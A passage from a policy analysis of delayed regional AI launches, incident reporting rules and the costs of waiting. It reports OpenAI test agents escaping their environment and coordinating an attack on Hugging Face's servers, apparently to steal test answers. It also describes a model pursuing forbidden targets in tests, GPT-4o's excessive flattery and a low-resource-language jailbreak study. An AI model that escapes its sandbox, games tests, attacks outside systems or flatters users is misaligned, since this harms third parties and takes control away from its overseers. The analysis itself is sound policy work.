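| EU AI Act and code of practice, most powerful models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

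The duties for high-risk systems would come closest to the surveillance that stents lacked. Besides reporting individual incidents, a company would have to collect data on its system's performance throughout the system's life. But the EU has postponed these duties to 2027 and 2028. According to King & Spalding's *EU & UK AI Round-up* (2025), the Commission also proposed delaying the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and the other duties can't be applied without those rules. The Commission had been due to prescribe a template for companies' monitoring plans, but proposed issuing guidance instead.

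The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply, but only to models that a company offers in the EU. If a company launches a model only in the United States, the Act gives Europe no right to reports about it during the wait, when Europe would need them. The gap is smaller when European developers can use a model from the first day, as they could with Claude 3 Opus, because under today's rules such a launch would bring the model within the Act at once.

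California's reports are not much more accessible to a foreign regulator. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says the state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but lists no foreign authorities. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, as Sidley's copy of the bill shows.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes names. The summary must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. A European regulator might learn from the summary that several developers had lost control of a model, but probably not which models or whether any of them was about to launch in Europe.

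### The attack that California's law did not cover

SB 53 also sets a high threshold for what counts as an incident. According to National Law Review, the incidents that count include a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around safety controls. A California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gave one user dangerous medical advice would fall far below that threshold.

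In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Pho's (2026) Mission Local article, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

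The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. According to KQED, Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own test. The reporting law had not required this detection or disclosure, and neither is guaranteed next time. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California that month to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

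In November, a state report prepared with expert advice recommended broadening incident reporting and giving California the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. This number matters because it suggests that the Hugging Face attack was not isolated. But it is vague and counts failures during companies' tests, not harms to the public after a launch. Nobody can calculate how often models escaped without knowing how many tests the companies ran.

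### Incidents without a count of use

People in any country can consult public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Both draw mainly on news reports and are good for discovering that a type of harm exists. A regulator in a later market could read the cases and ask a company whether its product can fail in the same way.

The collections can't show how common a harm is, because the number of reports depends on two other quantities:

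reports = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a database lists 20 incidents for a chatbot with 400 million users and five for another with 20 million. The second is five times as dangerous despite having a quarter as many incidents, because it has one per 4 million users and the first has one per 20 million. If journalists also report a given harm three times as often when it involves the first chatbot, because it is more famous, the true ratio is 15 to one.

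Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. British device makers issued 62 safety notices in 2006 and 757 in 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices can hardly have become 12 times as dangerous in four years, so most of the rise probably came from changes in reporting. A rise in reported AI incidents could likewise come from more harm per use, more use, or more interest from journalists.

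An empty list of incidents is no easier to interpret. A regulator can't apply the rule of three without knowing the number of users, so there could be no reported incidents because the product is safe or because hardly anybody uses it.

AI companies can fill this gap more easily than stent makers can, because they know how many conversations users have with their systems and often keep the text. Regulators in a later market could require figures from the first market before allowing a launch. For example, the company could have reviewers check a random sample of 10,000 conversations. If they found dangerous advice in six, the plausible range for the true rate would be about 2 to 13 per 10,000. This estimate wouldn't depend on users complaining or journalists taking an interest. Reviewing conversations would raise privacy problems, though, and regulators would need a way to check that the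 sample was random.

Conversation records would still leave out much of what happens to the user. They might show that a chatbot told someone to stop taking a medicine, but not whether the person did so or became ill. Finding that out would require linking the conversations to health records, much as a useful stent registry has to link the operation to the patient's later heart attacks.

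## What regions that received AI products late learned from the first markets

The table covers four AI products that reached the EU late or have not reached it yet, and compares what went wrong in the first market with what Europeans later received. The last column matters because a region can gain less by waiting when a problem is fixed worldwide.

| Product | Failure in the first market | Known before the EU launch? | Did it change the later version? | Would the repair have reached Europe anyway? |
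|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence | False summaries of news alerts | Yes, by about three months | Yes, Apple had switched off news summaries | Yes, in the same software update |
| AI Overviews | Absurd or misleading search answers | Yes, by ten months | Yes, Google had repaired the system | Yes |
| ChatGPT Health | Emergencies rated less urgent than they were, in tests | Yes, the EU is still waiting | Unclear | Mostly, through models that all ChatGPT users share |
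| Meta AI | None that affected the launch | Not applicable | No, a regulator's objections did | No, the change was only for Europe |

### Apple's false news alerts

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's phones and computers, can summarize notifications. In December 2024 it turned BBC news into a false alert that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that people found similar mistakes in summaries of Sky News, the New York Times and the Washington Post. The BBC complained that month, and Apple replied in January by promising to make the role of AI clearer. When the criticism continued, Apple switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

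iPhone users in the EU first got Apple Intelligence on 31 March 2025, as Apple (2025) announced, so they never saw the faulty news summaries on their phones. They did start with a safer product than the first users had. But Apple had made the repair in an ordinary software update, which would have reached European iPhones in January if the product had been there. The update also covered Macs, on which Europeans could already run Apple Intelligence in English. The wait therefore spared European iPhone users about three months of occasional false headlines and cost them five months' use of everything else in the product.

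Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep its summary feature off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No amount of use elsewhere could prove that. By the rule of three, a million summaries without a mistake would show only that the error rate was below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence.

Apple brought news summaries back in 2025 with iOS 26, its next major release. People who turned them on saw a warning in red that a summary might change a headline's meaning, and could report mistakes to Apple, according to 9to5Mac. A month after the general release, 9to5Mac thought the summaries were performing better, although Apple had explained little about what it had changed. European iPhone users also had the product by then, so this time they weren't learning from the experience of earlier users elsewhere.

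Some of the original wait may have been for language support. Apple Intelligence had worked only in varieties of English until the day it reached European iPhones, when Apple added French, German, Italian, Spanish and other languages worldwide. A commentator quoted in *Apple Intelligence Available in EU* therefore doubted that Apple had delayed the product in the region at all. If that is right, most Europeans lost less than five months of useful service, but they could also learn less from American experience, because it concerned summaries in English.

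### Google's search answers

Google's AI search summaries, AI Overviews, went wrong much faster. Within about two weeks of the American launch in May 2024, people had shared answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. The rock advice came from a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the glue advice came from a discussion forum.

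Google had tested AI Overviews with sample searches, deliberate attempts to break it, and a share of real search traffic. Google (2024) conceded that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". Practically nobody had searched for how many rocks to eat before screenshots of the answer spread. Many people then started looking for other ridiculous answers, and some faked them. Early publicity thus led to testing that a quiet trial with ordinary users would not have produced.

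Some failures were also too rare for testers to find easily. By Google's own count, fewer than 1 in 7 million unique searches with an AI Overview produced an answer that broke the company's content rules, for instance by being harmful or obscene. At a rate of 1 in 7 million, testers would need about 21 million different searches for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Google's count excludes answers that were merely wrong, which were far more common.

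Google made more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews within about two weeks of the American launch, such as limiting the use of satire and forum posts and showing fewer overviews for nonsensical questions. The European launch came in spring 2025, 45 weeks after the American one and about 43 weeks after these repairs. Countries that received AI Overviews in the second half of 2024 also got the repaired version, but sooner than Europe.

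Google may have improved the answers in other ways during those 43 weeks, but every region that already had the product would have received those improvements too. A change of model well after the European launch seems to have had a large effect. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,326 searches in which answers were accurate 85 per cent of the time with Gemini 2 and 91 per cent with Gemini 3. Google disputes the method because one AI system graded another on a test set that Google considers full of errors. If the figures are roughly right, the share of wrong answers fell by two fifths.

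Ten months of American use also did not expose every serious problem. In January 2026, 20 months after the American launch, the Guardian asked medical experts to check AI Overviews and found that the summaries gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex or ethnicity. A patient with an abnormal result could conclude that it was fine. It took expert review to find this problem, since most users cannot tell that a plausible range is wrong. Google then removed the summaries for two of these searches, according to Gizmodo, but Android Authority noted that it did so only for specific phrases, not for health searches in general.

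### An update that everyone received at once

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT, and released the new version everywhere within about a day. The new version was excessively flattering, praising bad ideas and encouraging harmful decisions. Users complained over the following weekend, and OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April, three days after finishing the release of the new one. The restoration took about another day.

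A region that received each update a week late would have avoided this one. But it would also have received every improvement a week late, including repairs, unless OpenAI exempted them from the delay. Because OpenAI reversed the change so quickly, the delay would have spared the region at most a few days of bad advice. That matters very little to most people, but a great deal to someone who stopped taking medication because the chatbot encouraged it.

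A small trial group is not necessarily a better solution, because OpenAI had already used one. The company reported in May 2025 that it had given the new version to a small share of users before the full release, and that they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because the users' reactions and its other test results were good.

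The trial could have caught the problem with few people. If 5 per cent of conversations contained dangerous flattery, reviewers who read 100 at random would have a 99.4 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. But they would have had to regard the flattery as a fault, and the people being flattered often did not. A longer trial that measured the same approval ratings would have been no more useful. With AI Overviews, the difficulty was finding the fault. Anyone could see that people should not eat rocks, but a tester would have had to think of asking about it.

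### ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health is the best 2026 candidate for a product on which Europe gained by waiting. It lets people connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, so that the chatbot can take them into account. OpenAI introduced it on 7 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, people in most countries could join the waiting list, but those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not. Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* that OpenAI confirmed Britain and the EU would have to wait for further work on compliance.

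Seven weeks later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients, varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative had played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers about how urgently the patient needed care. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52 per cent), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

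Those 64 answers concerned only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The plausible range for the error rate would be roughly 40 to 64 per cent if the answers were independent, but they are not, because they include answers to 16 versions of the same asthma case. ChatGPT Health made no such mistake in another 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies.

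Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a description of a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. All 16 answers included a banner with a crisis line when the description covered only symptoms. The banner appeared in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the high rate of missed emergencies came partly from Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, in which the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. In one comparison, an OpenAI model recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely.

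Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tried the original cases on six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the same four emergency descriptions, without the variations, the models missed the emergency 17 per cent of the time with the original wording and format. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50 per cent. But all of those misses were advice to see a doctor the same day, which counted as wrong because the patient should have gone to an emergency department immediately. So the 52 per cent figure is a poor estimate of how often real users would get dangerous advice, though the tests do not show that such advice is rare.

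The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia, where they work. A late launch can prevent a region's own experts from checking a product before the public there receives it. The original test required 960 questions and access to the product, not months of American use, so a European regulator could have done the same in January if OpenAI had given it an account.

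Withholding ChatGPT Health also left Europeans exposed to most of the risk in these tests, because they could ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions. On the 60 basic descriptions, ChatGPT Health chose an acceptable level of urgency 80 per cent of the time, against an average of 82 per cent for the six general models. The researchers did not run all the tests at the same time, so the two-point difference means little, but there is no sign that the general models were much safer. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit alleging that advice from ChatGPT, which Europeans already use, delayed treatment for a blood clot in the lungs.

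The improvements reached them in the same way. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a new default model, free to all users, was better at recognising when somebody needed urgent care. Automated checks flagged factual problems in 71 per cent fewer health responses than two months earlier. OpenAI did not publish either rate, so the fall could have been from 10 per cent to 2.9 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.29 per cent. It measured this on billions of messages a week from ChatGPT's users, including Europeans who were still waiting for the separate product.

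OpenAI changed ChatGPT Health after limited early use. More than 70 per cent of the early users' health conversations took place outside the app's health section, so when OpenAI launched the product to American adults in July, it let ChatGPT draw on connected health data in any conversation, with the user's permission, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). This makes the product more convenient, but a European privacy regulator might well have preferred the original design, which kept health data in one place.

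By default, the July version asked for permission each time it used the data. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains that new connections since September have followed the user's general setting for such tools, which allows "low-risk actions" by default. A regulator that had studied the July version would have to check the permission defaults again.

ChatGPT Health is only a partial exception. If it comes to Europe in 2027, people there will start with a much better model than the first American users had in January 2026, but so will Americans who sign up in 2027. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* reported on 17 November 2026 that there was still no release date for users outside the United States. European law cannot be the whole reason for the delay, because most countries outside Europe do not have the product either.

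A clearer exception would be a product that can do physical damage, such as a driverless taxi. A software update can't undo a crash, so waiting is more valuable than it is with a search engine. Markeviciute, in *Consumer waiting game*, lists driverless taxis among the technologies that American cities had and the EU had only in pilots. However, experience on wide roads in Phoenix may be a poor guide to driving in the centre of Rome.

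### Errors that depend on language and place

Some failures cannot be found in the first market because the conditions that cause them do not exist there. In June 2026 a court in Munich ruled against Google over AI Overviews that had falsely linked two local publishers to subscription traps and fraud. According to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, the software had confused the publishers with disreputable companies. Google said it would appeal.

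American users could have discovered that AI Overviews sometimes confuse one company with another, and Google could have reduced such errors everywhere. But few Americans search for the Munich publishers, so more American use was unlikely to reveal the falsehoods about them. The publishers needed a quick way to report and correct these falsehoods after the German launch.

Health advice depends even more on where the user lives. The crisis banner in Ramaswamy and colleagues' test refers people to 988, an American telephone line. One of their patients has a blood glucose of 320 milligrams per decilitre, which a British laboratory would report as about 17.8 millimoles per litre. A model that reads the American number correctly will probably read the British one correctly too, but Ramaswamy and colleagues did not check this. Testers can change the units, language and telephone number in an afternoon,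 so finding out does not take months.

A model's safeguards can also be weaker in some languages than in others. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, which have relatively little text for training models. GPT-4 gave usable help with about 1 per cent of the requests in English, but an attacker who could try all four languages got help with 79 per cent. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figures don't measure the gap in current models, but they do show that a reassuring result in English may not hold in another language.

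Delaying release where people speak those languages would not have solved this, because an attacker in Chicago can use a translation program to write in Zulu. A regional delay might protect only people who use the language innocently and get worse answers, and for them, too, the remedy is testing in their own language.

It is not clear that companies use a delay for such testing. Google mentioned "extensive testing" when it brought AI Overviews to nine European countries in March 2025, but did not describe it. *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe* (Budaraju, 2025) lists French and German for Switzerland but only English for Belgium, where people also speak both languages. Google evidently considered its French and German versions good enough to release, so language quality alone doesn't explain where it released them. MLex's *Google rolls out generative-AI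 search engine in EU countries* (2025) attributes the EU delay to compliance with digital rules.

### Bargaining over the design

Meta changed its AI assistant for Europe without any evidence that it had harmed American users. According to the think tank CEPA, Meta sent Europeans more than two billion notifications in May 2024 to tell them that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they filled in an objection form. After the Irish regulator objected, Meta launched the assistant in Europe in March 2025 with a model that had not been trained on those posts.

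American experience could not have resolved this dispute, because it was about whether Meta could use Europeans' posts without first asking them, not how well Meta AI worked. Waiting for a worldwide fix would not have helped either, since Meta did not consider its training methods a fault and had no plan to change them elsewhere. Europe got this change because a regulator could make it a condition of doing business in a market of 448 million people. Jackson (2025), in *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, describes such changes as a benefit of European law, which has often pushed companies towards more private designs.

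Vera Jourová, who led the European Commission's work on the GDPR, accepted that new technology might come "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else" in return for some assurance that it would do people good. Meta AI reached Europe 18 months after its American release, three times her upper figure. The Irish regulator is responsible for at most half of that delay, because Meta had already offered the assistant to Americans for nine months before the regulator intervened.

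Suppose a delay secures a change worth *v* a month to the region for *n* months, and the region loses a benefit of *b* for each month without the product. A delay of *L* months is worthwhile if *vn* is greater than *bL*. For a nine-month delay and a change that lasts five years, *v* has to be more than 15 per cent of *b*, which is easy to imagine if the change fixes a serious privacy problem.

Meta's main concession, keeping European adults' public posts out of AI training, did not last nearly that long. In May 2025 the Irish regulator announced that Meta had made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, and by the end of the month Meta had started training on those posts. If keeping them out for two months had been the only gain, those two months would have had to be worth nine months of access to the assistant. But Europeans have also kept the clearer notices and easier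 form. These protect even people who post on Facebook but never use Meta AI, and who lost nothing while the assistant was unavailable.

Companies can also use delays to bargain. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believe that American companies hold products back to weaken the rules, while the companies say they are being prudent. Either way, European users lose out too, and neither side has to compensate them.

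## What people lose while they wait for an AI system

Losses from a late launch are hard to measure because nobody records the work people would have done with the product. Researchers can estimate these losses better when a product suddenly becomes unavailable in one country but stays available in its neighbours, as happened with ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

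On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after discovering that some users could see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Among other objections, the regulator saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the system. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March. In April the Garante offered to suspend its order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

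By then OpenAI had published a page telling users and non-users what personal data it used for training, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023). It had also introduced a form that let people keep their chats out of training. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that the form was for all European users, so the French and the Portuguese got it too, although only Italians had lost access to ChatGPT.

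The Garante later fined OpenAI, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026 on jurisdictional grounds. The court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, according to PPC Land.

### What happened to programmers' work

The first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), appeared while the block was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They looked mainly at releases, which are finished versions of software that others can install. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or another organisation, the chance of a release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered.

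This result is fragile. Only 2.4 per cent of these programmers released anything on an average day. The fall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10 to 90 per cent. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for programmers without an affiliation. The paper's summary nevertheless describes the result as a 50 per cent fall in "output".

Italians also looked for ways around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. The number of people using Tor bridges, a hard-to-detect way into an anonymity network, was about 9 per cent higher that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time setting up these tools. If so, the missing releases resulted from the disruption of a sudden block, which a region still waiting for its first launch would not suffer.

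A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached different conclusions. They studied more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days before the block and four after it began. Overall output did not change, but less experienced programmers, defined as those with accounts created since 2017, did more. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from an average of 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced programmers resolved fewer reported bugs and requests, though the evidence for that is weaker.

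One explanation is that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. Because they had no data on how anyone used ChatGPT, they also acknowledge that it may have been a distraction.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the entire block. Italian programmers' output, counted as new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4 per cent while ChatGPT was blocked. The average programmer recorded 5.9 such actions a week, so the drop amounts to about one fewer every two and a half weeks. Output fell by 15.2 per cent in the quarter of programmers with the newest accounts, and there was no clear effect in the other quarters.

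The longer period may explain part of the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect on software, which people design, write and test in repeated rounds. Their average results for all programmers were similar when they looked only at the first week of the block, but they do not report that check for beginners. They also defined beginners more narrowly and used different comparison countries, and either difference might contribute to the disagreement. Their 6.4 per cent is the better estimate of the average loss because it covers more people for longer, but it is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

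Even 6.4 per cent may understate the loss for programmers who relied on ChatGPT, because the average includes programmers who never used it and those who got around the block. If a third of all the programmers had been using it and only they lost output, their loss would have been about 19 per cent. However, programmers who write more code do not necessarily produce more that is useful.

Italians could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky believed that Claude and Google's Bard were available too, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in Italy. Output fell by 5.2 per cent in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in projects written in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from the similarity of these figures that few people switched to Copilot.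 The difference could be due to chance, but a smaller fall in the supported languages is what one would expect if Copilot made up for some of the loss.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, examined whether Italy's block on ChatGPT lowered share prices. They matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 others in the EU and the UK by industry, size and profitability. They classed companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed, because ChatGPT could help with more of their employees' tasks. During the block, shares in exposed Italian companies did about 9 per cent worse than the comparison predicted. Small and young companies also did worse, but the Italian market as a whole showed no clear effect.

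Nine per cent is far more than four weeks' use could be worth. If a company valued at 15 times its annual profit earned nothing for a month, it would lose one twelfth of a year's profit, or about 0.6 per cent of its value. The shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the block had damaged investors' confidence in how Italy would regulate AI. Unrelated news about a few large companies could also have contributed, because the estimate weights companies by size.

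Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares analysts who covered the same Italian company. During the block, those based in Italy became 10.9 per cent less likely to issue a forecast than those based elsewhere. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on this result. It adds that the forecasts became less accurate and that the drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked AI-assisted. Its abstract no longer mentions the 9 per cent figure.

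### Why one late model costs less than losing AI

All these studies concern an early chatbot that people had used for a few months at most. Current models are much better, so people would lose more benefit if they lost all of them than they did when they lost ChatGPT in 2023. Newer research has not measured that loss. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) studies how small investors trade without ChatGPT, but it uses 21 outages from 2023 and 2024.

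People usually lose much less from a late launch today than they did from Italy's 2023 block, because they can use another model. In early 2025 the Garante restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which had recorded millions of downloads within days, according to Garante (2026). By then Italians could use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude instead. A study of the DeepSeek block would be a better guide to what people lose when one model is unavailable than any study of the 2023 block.

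The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that could run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the most advanced models. So even if every leading company stayed out of a region, people there could have today's best AI abilities on their own computers within about a year.

Prices fall while a region waits. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the price drops by 39 per cent during a 71-day wait like the one for the Claude 3 Opus web application. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level, at about 75-fold a year, or 57 per cent in 71 days. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. A region that waits misses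 the weeks when the model is most expensive, so it loses less than the full value of using it.

Estimates of this fall in price vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier figures from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, but many customers move to newer models that use more computation per answer. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts market prices for model quality and finds that they roughly halve each year, or fall by about 13 per cent in 71 days, but that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Someone who pays for finished work may therefore save nothing by waiting.

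### The cost of a 71-day wait

The loss from waiting depends heavily on what else is available, as a rough calculation with illustrative inputs shows. Suppose a new assistant saves an office worker two hours a week, an hour is worth €20, and the subscription costs €5 a week. The worker gains €35 a week after paying the subscription. The next-best assistant costs the same but saves only nine tenths as much time, so the worker gains €31 a week with it and loses €4 for each week without the new one. The table compares this case with three others.

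| What the worker can use during the wait | Weekly loss | Loss over 71 days |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | €35 | €355 |
| One that saves 70 per cent as much time | €12 | €122 |
| One that saves 90 per cent as much time | €4 | €41 |
| The same, until an equally good rival arrives after 30 days | €4, then nothing | €17 |

For a million such workers, the wait costs €355 million if they have no assistant and €41 million if they have the next-best one. Two hours a week is plausible, since 6.4 per cent of a 40-hour week is about 2.6 hours. However, Bonabi and colleagues counted actions on GitHub rather than hours.

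The Claude 3 Opus wait belongs near the bottom of the table because Europeans already had ChatGPT and developers could build Opus into other products from the first day. Delaying a single model like this would be worthwhile if it spared each worker more than about €41 of expected harm. That threshold is much lower than €355, but most of the delays in the record did little to make products safer.

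An average also understates the loss for people who have no close substitute. A blind person waiting for the first assistant that can reliably describe live video does not get nine tenths of its benefit from a text chatbot. GovAI found that image, audio and video features faced higher barriers in Europe than text did, so such losses may be fairly common.

### Why the losses could grow

The same percentage gap between two models costs more when the models do more work. If the new assistant in the example saved ten hours a week instead of two, waiting would cost €203 per worker who had the next-best assistant in the meantime, and €1,978 per worker who had none. People are giving AI more work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, and that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be at work if they run on cheap models, though that number is an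 upper bound. But when Epoch AI tested six current models on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*, 2026).

Falling prices can also increase what people lose by waiting. When AI becomes cheap enough to check every invoice or translate every email, people find more uses for it, and a region with no access misses all of them. The loss is small for a region that lacks only one model and can buy a rival at the same low price.

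Some losses may continue after the wait ends. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest programmers had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. Italians also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the block, although the evidence for this is weak. Workers who start late with a new kind of tool may also need time to catch up, unless they have practised on something similar.

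A substitute helps least in security work. Suppose a new model can find 100 exploitable flaws in a hospital's software and an older one can find 90 of them. An older model that is nine tenths as good may be nearly good enough for office work, but if the hospital fixes only those 90 flaws, an attacker with the new model can use any of the other ten. ENISA's weeks of waiting for Mythos could therefore have done harm even though it had other models to use.

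## AI harms that cross borders, and release staged by user

The comparison with medicines does not hold for several of the most serious AI harms, because they can reach people in countries where the model is not on sale.

| Harm | Who needs access to the model | Does a local delay protect people? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical advice | The person who follows it | Yes |
| An AI agent that deletes its user's files | The user | Yes |
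| Fraud | A fraudster in any country | Only from local fraudsters |
| Cyberattack | An attacker in any country | Only from local attackers |
| A contagious biological weapon | An attacker in any country | Only from local attackers |
| A system that escapes its developer's control | The developer | No |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face belongs in the last row. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test inside the company, so it made no difference where OpenAI sold its products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes later tests designed to elicit similar behaviour. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of these tests, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. If Astra behaves as well outside the tests, people are safer even in countries that don't have it.

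In the main example of the earlier calculation, no wait is worthwhile if more than about 58 per cent of the harm reaches the later market anyway. The threshold is lower if people there would also use the model to defend themselves. One bank with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview used it to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If such defensive uses are worth half as much to a region as all its other uses, a month's wait forgoes 1.5 units of benefit instead of 1, and the threshold falls to 37.5 per cent.

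A delay across a large region could still help everybody a little, because fewer criminals would have easy access to the model. That depends on whether the company can keep people in the region from using it.

### Open weights and evasion

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't control who uses the model. People who download the weights can run the model without the filters the company uses in its own service, and can retrain it to refuse less. A licence that excludes a region, like the one Meta wrote for its Llama 3.2 image models, will stop a European hospital with a legal department from using the model, but it won't stop a criminal. The region therefore loses the model's legitimate uses while remaining exposed to attacks.

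Withholding even a closed model protects a region only temporarily, because other developers catch up. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of those companies published its model's weights, withholding Mythos from a region would no longer keep that level of hacking ability from anyone.

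People can also get around a regional block on a closed model, as some Italians tried to do when they lost access to ChatGPT. Such a block mostly stops people who don't care enough to evade it, and a professional attacker probably would.

### The American order of June 2026

The US government has tried to restrict access to AI models by nationality. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, an export control directive ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

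Checking the passports of people who logged in would not have been enough, because other companies had built the models into their own software, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. If a foreign programmer in Chicago used an internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5, that could also count as an export.

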